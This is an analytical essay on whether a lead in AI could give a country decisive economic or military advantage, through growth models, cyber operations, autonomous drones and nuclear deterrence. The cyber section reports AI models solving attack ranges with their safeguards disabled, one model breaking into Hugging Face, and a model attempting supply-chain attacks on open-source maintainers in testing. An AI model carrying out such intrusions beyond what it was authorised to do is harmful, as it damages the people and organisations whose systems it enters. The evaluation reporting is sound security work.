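A country with 60% of world output might capture only 60% of this energy, which would leave its relative position unchanged. To become dominant this way, it would need an advantage from arriving first that let it take nearly all of the energy. Davidson leaves open whether such an advantage exists. Other countries would have strong reason to resist if they saw what was coming, unless the leader could convincingly promise to respect their sovereignty.

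Space could still make an existing advantage permanent. Suppose a technological lead gives one country 90% of world output. Once its technology can't improve any further, the others catch up. But if it has already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, the others will have only a tenth of them even after matching its technology. This argument assumes that the country has already outgrown the others on Earth, so it would still need to control the diffusion of its technology.

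### A lead that feeds on itself

In Davidson's equation, a country pulls ahead because growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models how a lead might widen for other reasons. It describes a self-reinforcing economic lead that grows until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time. Like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this is a capacity that a country might have without using it to dominate anyone.

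The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI.
- The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how much work AI does across the economy.
- The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.

The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person, Δy, is:

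Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If the technology and deployment gaps are both 0.5 and the blocs have equal capital, the income gap is 0.7, so the leader is twice as rich. If investors respond by giving the leader proportionally more capital, the income gap rises to 1, and the leader is 2.7 times as rich.

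Sytsma gives the leader a temporary head start and then lets it fade. If hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps afterwards change each year as follows:

- Change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz
- Change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

The two λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. They are negative if the follower catches up through copying and adoption. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much use increases as technology improves. The model represents an intelligence explosion with a positive λx, which means that better AI directly widens the technology gap.

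A lead can also grow when both λ terms are negative, provided that βρ is greater than λxλz. Better technology then leads to more use, which improves the technology further, and this loop, which Sytsma calls a flywheel, is stronger than the follower's ability to catch up.

If λx = −0.15 and λz = −0.2, then λxλz is 0.03. The lead grows if β and ρ are both 0.2, because their product is 0.04, and shrinks if they are both 0.1, because their product is 0.01. Assuming that capital adjusts quickly and the gaps start at 0.5 each, the leader's income is initially 2.7 times the follower's. After 20 years, it is about 5.4 times the follower's in the first case and about 1.3 times in the second.

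In the first case, the leader would pull ahead slowly, taking about 58 years to become a hundred times as rich. A follower would have decades to change its policies, so crossing the mathematical threshold does not by itself prevent the follower from catching up.

If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware allows, the amount of hardware limits what it can learn. Scarce hardware slows the leader down, but it can also become a barrier to the follower if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware. With quick capital adjustment, the lead widens if:

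βμ > λx(λh + μ)

λh is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself, and μ is how strongly extra income increases it. Sytsma relates a μ of 0.003 to current spending on computing infrastructure, about 0.3% of output, and a μ of 0.1 to a wartime effort of about 10%.

With λx = −0.15 again, λh = −0.2 and β = 0.2, the lead widens if μ is 0.1, because the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.015. If μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.0225, so the lead shrinks. The lead widens only if μ is above about 0.086, which is close to the wartime end of the range. To widen its lead, a country would need either a huge programme of investment or much stronger learning from use than in this example.

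### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let capital adjust either quickly or slowly, which makes eight combinations with 500 runs each. For every run, he drew the other main values at random from wide ranges.

The lead was self-reinforcing in about 79% of the runs and faded in the other 21%. In about 51% of all runs, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. If two blocs start out equal, this requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. A longer head start hardly affected whether the lead was self-reinforcing, but it made extreme outcomes more common. When capital adjusted quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 62% of runs with a two-year head start.

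Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and 2 through the flywheel alone. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach the gap, and the others usually took longer.

Sytsma then tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced computing with limits on the leader's ability to expand its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

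| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial prevented about 25% of the hundredfold gaps that involved an intelligence explosion when the follower acted at the earliest point tested. Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully, which fits the runs with an intelligence explosion quite well. In the other runs, the timing of strong denial made little difference early on, while strengthening the policy from weak to strong tripled its success rate. The results for those runs are based on only about 80 cases.

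In practice, a follower may be unable to carry out these policies. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would find it hard to keep chips from that rival unless it controlled an essential part of the supply chain. The timing result gives such a follower a reason to act before the gap is large, when its motives would be harder to distinguish from ordinary rivalry.

### How far to trust the model

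The share of runs in which the lead widened is weak evidence of how likely this is in reality. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were positive. In his equations, a positive λx always makes the lead self-reinforcing. About 62 of the 79 percentage points in that share therefore follow from how often he assumed an intelligence explosion.

The top of that range also depends on a series of guesses. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that automating AI research could make software progress several times faster. He assumed that half of this progress would matter for the wider economy and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up despite copying. These assumptions give about 0.5, but assuming the leader keeps a tenth instead of a quarter would give about 0.2.

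β and ρ are even less certain. Sytsma drew both from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that these effects have no empirical precedent. At a β of 1, a leader that uses AI 2.7 times as effectively as its rival would gain a further 2.7-fold technological advantage every year from learning alone. Without an intelligence explosion and with unlimited hardware, about 86% of draws from Sytsma's ranges would satisfy the flywheel condition. If he had drawn β and ρ from 0 to 0.2 instead, only about 17% would. Evidence on how much companies actually learn from deploying AI would therefore be more useful than more simulations.

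Some of the model's simplifications make dominance more likely. It leaves out most trade and any alliances that followers might form, so several objections that Davidson had to answer don't arise in it. It also keeps the rate of catching up constant, although a follower may have more to copy as the gap grows. If that rate rose with the gap, Sytsma notes, the lead could settle at a very large but finite size. He also assumes that AI works reliably and stays under human control.

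The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. Sytsma shows in an appendix that the advantage can still arise if AI replaces people only partly, but deploying more AI then adds less to output as long as human work remains important. His conclusion that a lead can become self-reinforcing in more than one way still holds despite these criticisms, but the percentages should not be treated as forecasts.

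### How much growth economists expect

Most economists expect far less growth than either Davidson's argument or the hundredfold runs would require. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government and private medium-run forecasts are typically around 2%.

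Most economists expected growth to stay close to its historical trend, even though the average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They pointed to slow adoption, ageing populations, policy responses and possible shortages of infrastructure. Even if progress was rapid and AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050.

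The White House has considered the same question by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest in what historians call the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collects estimates that AI could raise output by 1% to 45%, mostly over about ten years. Even if the United States gained the full 45% and everyone else gained nothing, its share of world output would rise only from 25% to about 33%.

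Those estimates assume that AI replaces only some human labour. The council also cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and output grows by 45% a year. The council left AGI out of its own analysis, so we cannot use its figures to judge whether Davidson is right about a world with AGI.

These growth rates lead to very different results over time. The next table shows how long the United States would take to go from 25% to 50% of world output if the rest of the world grew by 2% a year.

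| US growth | Time to reach half of world output |
|---|---|
| 3.5% a year | 75 years |
| 45% a year | 3.1 years |
| Doubling every year | 1.6 years |
| Doubling every month | 1.6 months |

Davidson has estimated that physical capital might double in about a year after AGI. At that pace, a four-month lead would raise the American share from 25% to only about 29%. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country a few months ahead would therefore have to grow far faster or keep rivals from using comparable AI for much longer than its original lead. A very fast intelligence explosion might produce the most extreme growth rates, but factories, mines and power stations would have to expand almost as quickly as software improved.

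The survey is good evidence that explosive growth is not the mainstream expectation, but weaker evidence that it is impossible, because nobody has a record of forecasting the effects of machines that outperform people at most work. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed much more about the rapid scenario than in their overall forecasts. Experts' disagreements about the long run came mainly from different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how fast they expected AI to improve, so better AI benchmarks alone are unlikely to resolve them.

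### Spreading AI at home and keeping it from rivals

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic leadership depends mainly on how widely a country spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through its own economy, rather than on inventing the best technology first. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power by using machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan's success in consumer electronics and memory chips led many people to expect it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding attributes this to computing spreading more widely in the American economy.

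Ding explains these differences largely by education and training. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a new technology to one industry after another. He similarly attributes Britain's success in the Industrial Revolution to its large supply of skilled mechanics. On this account, a country could have the best AI and still fall behind one that used slightly worse AI more widely.

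According to the council's figures, the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, although the data covered only 10 to 20% of global capacity. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, where the government also spent heavily. But the performance gap between countries' best models was relatively small, and people used AI in many countries. The United States accounted for only 19% of ChatGPT traffic, and Israel and Singapore used Anthropic's Claude the most per person.

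American companies are adopting AI fairly quickly, but from a low base. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, about 10% of firms used it to produce goods and services in September 2025, up from less than 4% in 2023. At that pace, about a quarter of a percentage point a month, it would take roughly another 13 years to reach half of all firms. Using AI for a few tasks is also very different from reorganising a business around it. The council notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that companies had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

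Ding's theory might apply less well to AGI. People had to learn to use steam engines and computers, whereas AI that could do any job could also do the engineering work needed to introduce it into a business. This would remove much of the skills shortage he considers decisive. Companies would still need electricity, equipment and permission from regulators, and managers would have to trust the systems with important work. Adoption could therefore be much faster than in the past but still lag behind improvements in the AI itself.

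Spreading AI quickly at home may also make it harder to keep from rivals. Thousands of businesses need access to the technology, and many of them have foreign staff, factories and customers. The council describes a policy of establishing American dominance partly through technology exports. Exports to allies could strengthen the kind of bloc Davidson has in mind, and would earn money for more hardware. But if the technology reached rivals through those allies, the United States would lose the exclusive access it would need to outgrow its rivals.

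## How superiority in AI could become military superiority

A country does not need half of world output to win a war, so a lead in AI might bring military dominance sooner than economic dominance. The quickest way would be a sudden breakthrough, or "wonder weapon". Mitre (2025), a vice president at RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI might produce one. His example was a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computers that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike". In nuclear strategy, a splendid first strike is one that leaves the enemy unable to hit back. Mitre based the testimony on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd.

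Mitre also described a slower process, in which armies adopt AGI on a large scale and the balance of power shifts as a result. For example, AI might make it easier to find enemy forces than to hide from them, or favour large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. A country with a short lead could use a wonder weapon before rivals had anything similar, but a slow change would give them time to catch up.

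### Faster weapons research

AI might find a wonder weapon by trying far more ideas than human scientists can. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) compares the costs for codebreaking. Six specialists who each earn $20,000 a month might produce one promising idea a year, for more than $1 million. AI systems could generate and test a thousand new algorithms within minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each algorithm would cost 30 cents, so the search would be worthwhile even if each AI idea were three million times less likely to work than a $1 million human idea.

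The method depends on answers being easy to check. A computer can quickly test whether a codebreaking algorithm works. Generous and colleagues count detecting undersea vehicles as the same kind of problem, but someone would eventually have to test a new detection method at sea against real submarines. Trying more ideas also doesn't help if no solution exists, and some codes may be unbreakable.

Turning a successful design into a weapon can take a decade or more. The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. AI can speed up the calculations involved. One AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, and Generous and colleagues consider weather modeling comparable to the physics simulations behind modern weapons. But faster simulation does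 little to shorten the time a shipyard needs to build a submarine.

As of November 2025, the three researchers knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They warn that a state would keep such a breakthrough secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that none exists. The researchers work at or with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They have an interest in the threat being taken seriously, because they recommend a large AI research effort at laboratories like it.

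### Cyber operations

A cyberweapon is software, so an attacker can use it without building a factory or a ship. But Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, concludes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, and that a shortage of experts has been the main limit. Cyberattacks are also hard to use when they are needed in a war, because attackers have to plan and synchronise them long in advance, according to *Tipping the Scales*, a report by the think tank CNAS (2025). AI could do the work of the missing experts and much of the planning.

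The best public evidence on how far AI can already do this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and gives AI models a target inside them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. Another range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Neither range had active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

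"Zero Energy" is much harder. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that blocks malicious programs. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. The models had to obtain data that would give them administrative control of the research network, without instructions on how to do so.

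| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

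AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for Zero Energy. The first and last rows are about eight months apart. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

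AISI's test was easier than most attacks in some ways. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A setup mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. No person or AI was watching the network and responding to intrusions, and Help Net Security notes that AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. But the models might have done better with better tools, a larger budget or human guidance.

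OpenAI's own classification fits the rapid rise in these results. In September 2026, the company classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cybersecurity level of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version of the framework describes that level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.

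Tests on real products have produced less dramatic results. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 tasks that involved attacking current software and hardware. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded against browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on tasks rated easy rose from 14% to 63%. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest tasks. In a separate assessment by OpenAI, however, GPT-6 Astra broke through the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, so its ability to defeat well-protected systems seems to depend on the system.

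### From a test network to a defended country

Disabling a country would be much harder than breaking into one simulated company. A country's power grids, banks, military headquarters and weapons run on thousands of separate networks, some with no internet connection. An attacker would have to enter the important ones, stay hidden, and then disrupt them all at about the same time.

The cost of running the models would not be much of an obstacle, since a thousand attacks would cost $168,000 at the Zero Energy price. Reliability is the harder problem. If a splendid first cyber strike has to disable 50 networks, and each attack has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all 50 succeed is about 0.5%. At 99% per attack, it is about 61%. But the attacks would not be independent, because many networks use the same software. An unknown flaw in that software could let an attacker into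 many networks at once, though a single security update could remove that access.

A country under attack would also respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the Zero Energy results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. When an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the company detected it almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. By then, however, the model had already breached a large corporate network.

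AI may eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers. Programmers could use it to remove flaws before they release software, leaving attackers fewer to exploit, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, which summarises RAND's 2026 study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Zachary Burdette and colleagues. But AI used for defence is itself a target, since anyone who took over a network's AI security monitor might gain access to everything it protects.

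*Tipping the Scales* argues the opposite. If the best AI is expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford it for every system, while an attacker can concentrate it on one. Both arguments may be right at different times. A country that got a much better model first could fix its own software and attack rivals before they fixed theirs. This opportunity would last only until rivals had a comparable model, which may not be long. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the sceptics' case, which by June 2026 included the fact that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

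The effects of even a successful strike might not last. Engineers can restore systems from backups, replace equipment and run some of it by hand. To take control, the attacker would need armed forces ready to move while the systems were down. It would also have to expect nuclear retaliation if its opponent still had nuclear weapons.

### Mass-produced autonomous weapons

AI can replace the pilot, which makes a military aircraft cheaper and easier to build in large numbers. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or years of pilot training, and an air force can store it like a missile until a war starts. ScienceBlog reports a RAND estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American Valkyrie would.

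To compare numbers with quality, the RAND researchers used Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. It applies when every fighter on one side can shoot at every fighter on the other. A force's strength is then:

effectiveness of each fighter × (number of fighters)²

The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In RAND's example, 950 cheaper drones face 300 superior jets that can destroy nine enemy aircraft for every jet lost. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

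The nine-to-one ratio comes from the Second World War, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. The RAND researchers suggest this may be about the largest advantage any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. If they are right, a country with a modest lead in AI could lose to one with slightly worse AI and far more drones. For the price of one J-20, an air force could buy 4.7 robotic fighters, and by the square law the J-20 would have to be 22 times as effective to be worth the money.

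This result depends on all the drones being able to fight at once. If terrain, range or poor communications let only a few engage at a time, numbers count for much less. The historical ceiling also may not hold for AI. Building a better jet in 1945 meant building fewer jets, but a better program can go into every drone an air force already has, so a country could improve its fleet without shrinking it.

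The main obstacle is manufacturing. AI can design a drone in software, but factories still have to produce the motors, sensors, batteries and explosives, and they take time to expand. Making drones fully autonomous has also been difficult. Scharre visited Ukraine in 2024 and reports in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that both sides used drones heavily but piloted most of them remotely, over a radio link. AI that could fly drones without that link would make jamming much less useful.

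### Intelligence and command

Finding the enemy first may be worth more than having better weapons, because a commander who knew where every enemy unit was, and where it would go next, might win with ordinary weapons. AI can compare satellite images, radar signals and intercepted messages much faster than human analysts. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a "race for analytic superiority".

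RAND's researchers doubt that AI will make war so transparent, because the side that wants to hide can use AI too. ScienceBlog describes their idea of "fog of war machines", which would coordinate decoys, produce fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. The machines would also leave some real forces visible to the enemy where that would add to the confusion.

The RAND researchers also point out that combining data from many sensors is a very hard computing problem. If a satellite, a radar and a listening post each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the three sets of detections. With 20 objects each, there are about 6 × 10³⁶. But a computer can often find a good match without checking every possibility, which weakens this argument. Their stronger argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information that its sensors never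 collected.

Missing information also limits what AI could do for command. A single AI general could in principle direct a whole army, but units at the front know things that headquarters does not, and radio jamming can cut the two off from each other. The researchers therefore expect armies to keep "mission command", in which senior officers set the objectives and local commanders decide how to achieve them. AI would help at both levels, but an army would gain little from faster analysis if its officers did not trust it or waited days for permission to act.

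### Why armies change slowly

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that general-purpose technologies transform armies over decades. Its main example is electricity. Engineers had practical generators in the 1870s, but some of the most important military uses, such as radar, appeared only in the 1940s. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. By May 1945, the British Army's corps for maintaining electrical and mechanical equipment had 158,000 members.

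They also compared Russia with Britain. Before the First World War, Russia had submarines about as good as its rivals', because a navy can operate submarines with a fairly small group of specialists. But its electrical industry was weak, and its army had few telephones and radio operators. At Tannenberg in 1914, German forces read Russian messages, including marching orders, and captured about 100,000 men.

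Ding and Dafoe conclude that if AI follows the same timeline as electricity, its main military effects may not come until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that electricity is only one case and that AI differs from it in important ways. Under their theory, a lead in AI could still matter, because armies that can draw on a large civilian AI industry should gain the most. That would favour the United States and China over other countries, without clearly favouring either over the other.

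In the 1991 Gulf War, about 795,000 coalition troops defeated an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost around 240 of their own, fewer than one in 3,000. The victory looks like evidence that technology can matter quickly, and many officers and analysts credited guided bombs, stealth aircraft and thermal sights. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the technology was so effective because it could exploit Iraqi mistakes. For example, the Iraqis piled loose sand around their tanks, which showed where the tanks were but didn't stop American shells. US Marines with older tanks also suffered few losses. When Biddle examined simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply if he removed either the advanced technology or the Iraqi mistakes.

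If Biddle is right, the same AI might make it easy to defeat a poorly trained army but make much less difference against a skilled one that hides, spreads out and adapts. But unlike a thermal sight, AI could also supply skill. It might warn an inexperienced commander about an exposed tank, or detect enemy mistakes too small for a human to exploit. Whether this widened the gap between two armies would depend on how soon both had such AI.

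Evidence on current adoption mostly supports the sceptics. Generous and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful AI models for many of its most important defence needs, because it lacked suitable computing facilities and bought technology too slowly. They thought China had integrated its AI companies and armed forces more closely. RAND's researchers consider military AI as much an organisational problem as a technical one. According to ScienceBlog, they warn that armies that add AI to their existing methods will lose to armies that rethink their methods.

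### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

AGI could speed up adoption in armies, as in businesses, by doing much of the skilled work. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that general-purpose technologies now raise productivity sooner than they used to. But AGI would have to speed up several very different kinds of work to bring a new weapon into use quickly.

- **Factories.** AI can improve production lines, but workers or robots have to build and supply them.
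- **Testing.** To be 95% confident that a weapon fails less than 1% of the time, an army needs about 299 tests in a row without a failure. Simulations can replace some of them if they are accurate, which itself requires physical tests.
- **Training.** An autonomous drone needs no pilot, but people still have to learn how to maintain it and when to trust it.
- **Doctrine.** An army has to work out how to fight with the weapon. AI could run thousands of simulated battles, but officers may resist changes that cost them authority, as they did with radio.

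Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to come into general use, including three years of design. If AI made design instantaneous, the remaining stages would still take seven years. To fit the whole process into a four-month lead, it would have to go 30 times faster overall. Political leaders could help by removing rules and overruling reluctant officers. Ding and Dafoe cite the view that it took the First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders to make the US Navy adopt radio fully. But leaders cannot speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete, and if they skip tests, the army may go to war with weapons that do not work.

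Slow adoption also keeps the leader's advantage small. If two armies both take ten years to adopt new AI and one starts four months earlier, its soldiers' weapons will be only four months ahead. A country could avoid much of the delay by improving machines it already owns. If it had built a large fleet of adaptable drones before it took the lead in AI, it might need only to update their software and test the update enough to trust it.

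## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest test of the claim that a lead in AI could bring world domination. Under Bostrom's definition, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would have to prevail over every nuclear-armed state, even on matters as important to that state as its territory or its government's survival. A country could have the best software, the most drones and the largest economy in the world and still be unable to give orders to a rival that can destroy its cities.

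Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined the question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Winter-Levy said that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who is willing to run a higher risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage on issues that Russia cares about enough. He added that the United States and South Korea together have an economy a thousand times the size of North Korea's but little ability to coerce it. North Korea is weaker evidence than it seems, because it can also shell Seoul with ordinary artillery, and nobody had conquered it before its first nuclear test in 2006.

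### What protects the ability to retaliate

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A state has it if enough of its warheads would survive to make an attack suicidal, even if its enemy has more. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, names hardening, concealment and redundancy as three ways to keep weapons safe. Reinforced silos protect missiles from anything but a very close hit. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive by being hard to find. With several kinds of weapon, no single invention defeats them all.

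Countries base their nuclear weapons in different ways. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks. Each country also has to protect the people and equipment that would pass on an order to retaliate. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command aircraft, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground.

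Hardening has weakened the most as a defense, largely without AI. Lieber and Press calculated that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017, because missiles had become much more accurate. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press 2023) gives two warheads from land-based missiles a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and about a 96% chance now. An attacker could once send at most two warheads at each silo, because the first explosions could destroy any that followed. According to Press, better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem, so an attacker can now send three or more.

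### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A 96% chance of destroying each silo is far too low for an attacker who has to destroy them all. If there are 100 silos and each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying every silo is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that at most two survive |
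|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 96% | 4 | 1.7% | 23% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker can raise its chance of destroying a silo by using more warheads. If two warheads have a 96% chance of destroying a silo, and they miss independently, each has an 80% chance. Three would then have a 99.2% chance and four a 99.84% chance. Against 100 silos, 300 warheads would have about a 45% chance of destroying them all, and 400 would have about an 85% chance. A large nuclear power might therefore come close to destroying all of another's silos, since it knows where they are. But the other country could launch its missiles before the warheads arrived, because a land-based missile takes almost 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China.

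How many surviving weapons an attacker could accept is a political question, and Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Many academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long shaped American policy, see a very large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. In the table, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon has a 37% chance of destroying them all, which is success by the first standard. If each surviving weapon could destroy one city and the attacker would accept losing two, its chance of success rises to 92%.

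### Finding submarines

A surviving submarine is much worse for the attacker than a surviving silo, because one submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each, the chance that at least one survives is about 40%.

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies detect submarines mainly by sound. Sound travels a long way through water only at low frequencies, and temperature, depth and other conditions distort it. Ships and sea life make the oceans noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater.

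AI might help find submarines by combining clues too faint to be useful separately, such as a sound on one sensor, a slight disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field and a wake on a radar image. It would be difficult to do this without producing many false alarms. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 30 million square miles of ocean, and an AI system wrongly reports a submarine in one of every million square miles. Each search would produce 30 false contacts, three times the number of submarines. The system could rule some out by following them over time, but this requires sensors that keep watching the same places.

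In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a country far ahead in AI could afford enough sensors to find submarines. He proposes large fleets of satellites that use radar to look for wakes and lasers to look for submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found. But the drones run out of power quickly and can communicate secretly only over short distances. The submarines' owner could also jam signals, sabotage sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

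Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, disagrees with Pimpale about satellites. He examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found a real but gradual gain only from AI that improves passive sonar (listening without sending out a signal). He concludes that, in the near term, none of these technologies meaningfully threatens submarines that are currently safe. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that the same sensors and drones can also protect submarines from whatever hunts them. Russia and China generally keep their missile submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect this way.

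But confidence in submarines has been wrong before. According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union often did not know that the Americans were following them. Press therefore describes submarines as "fail-deadly", because one breakthrough can expose a whole fleet without its owner noticing. This risk is not the same for every navy. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines were becoming vulnerable.

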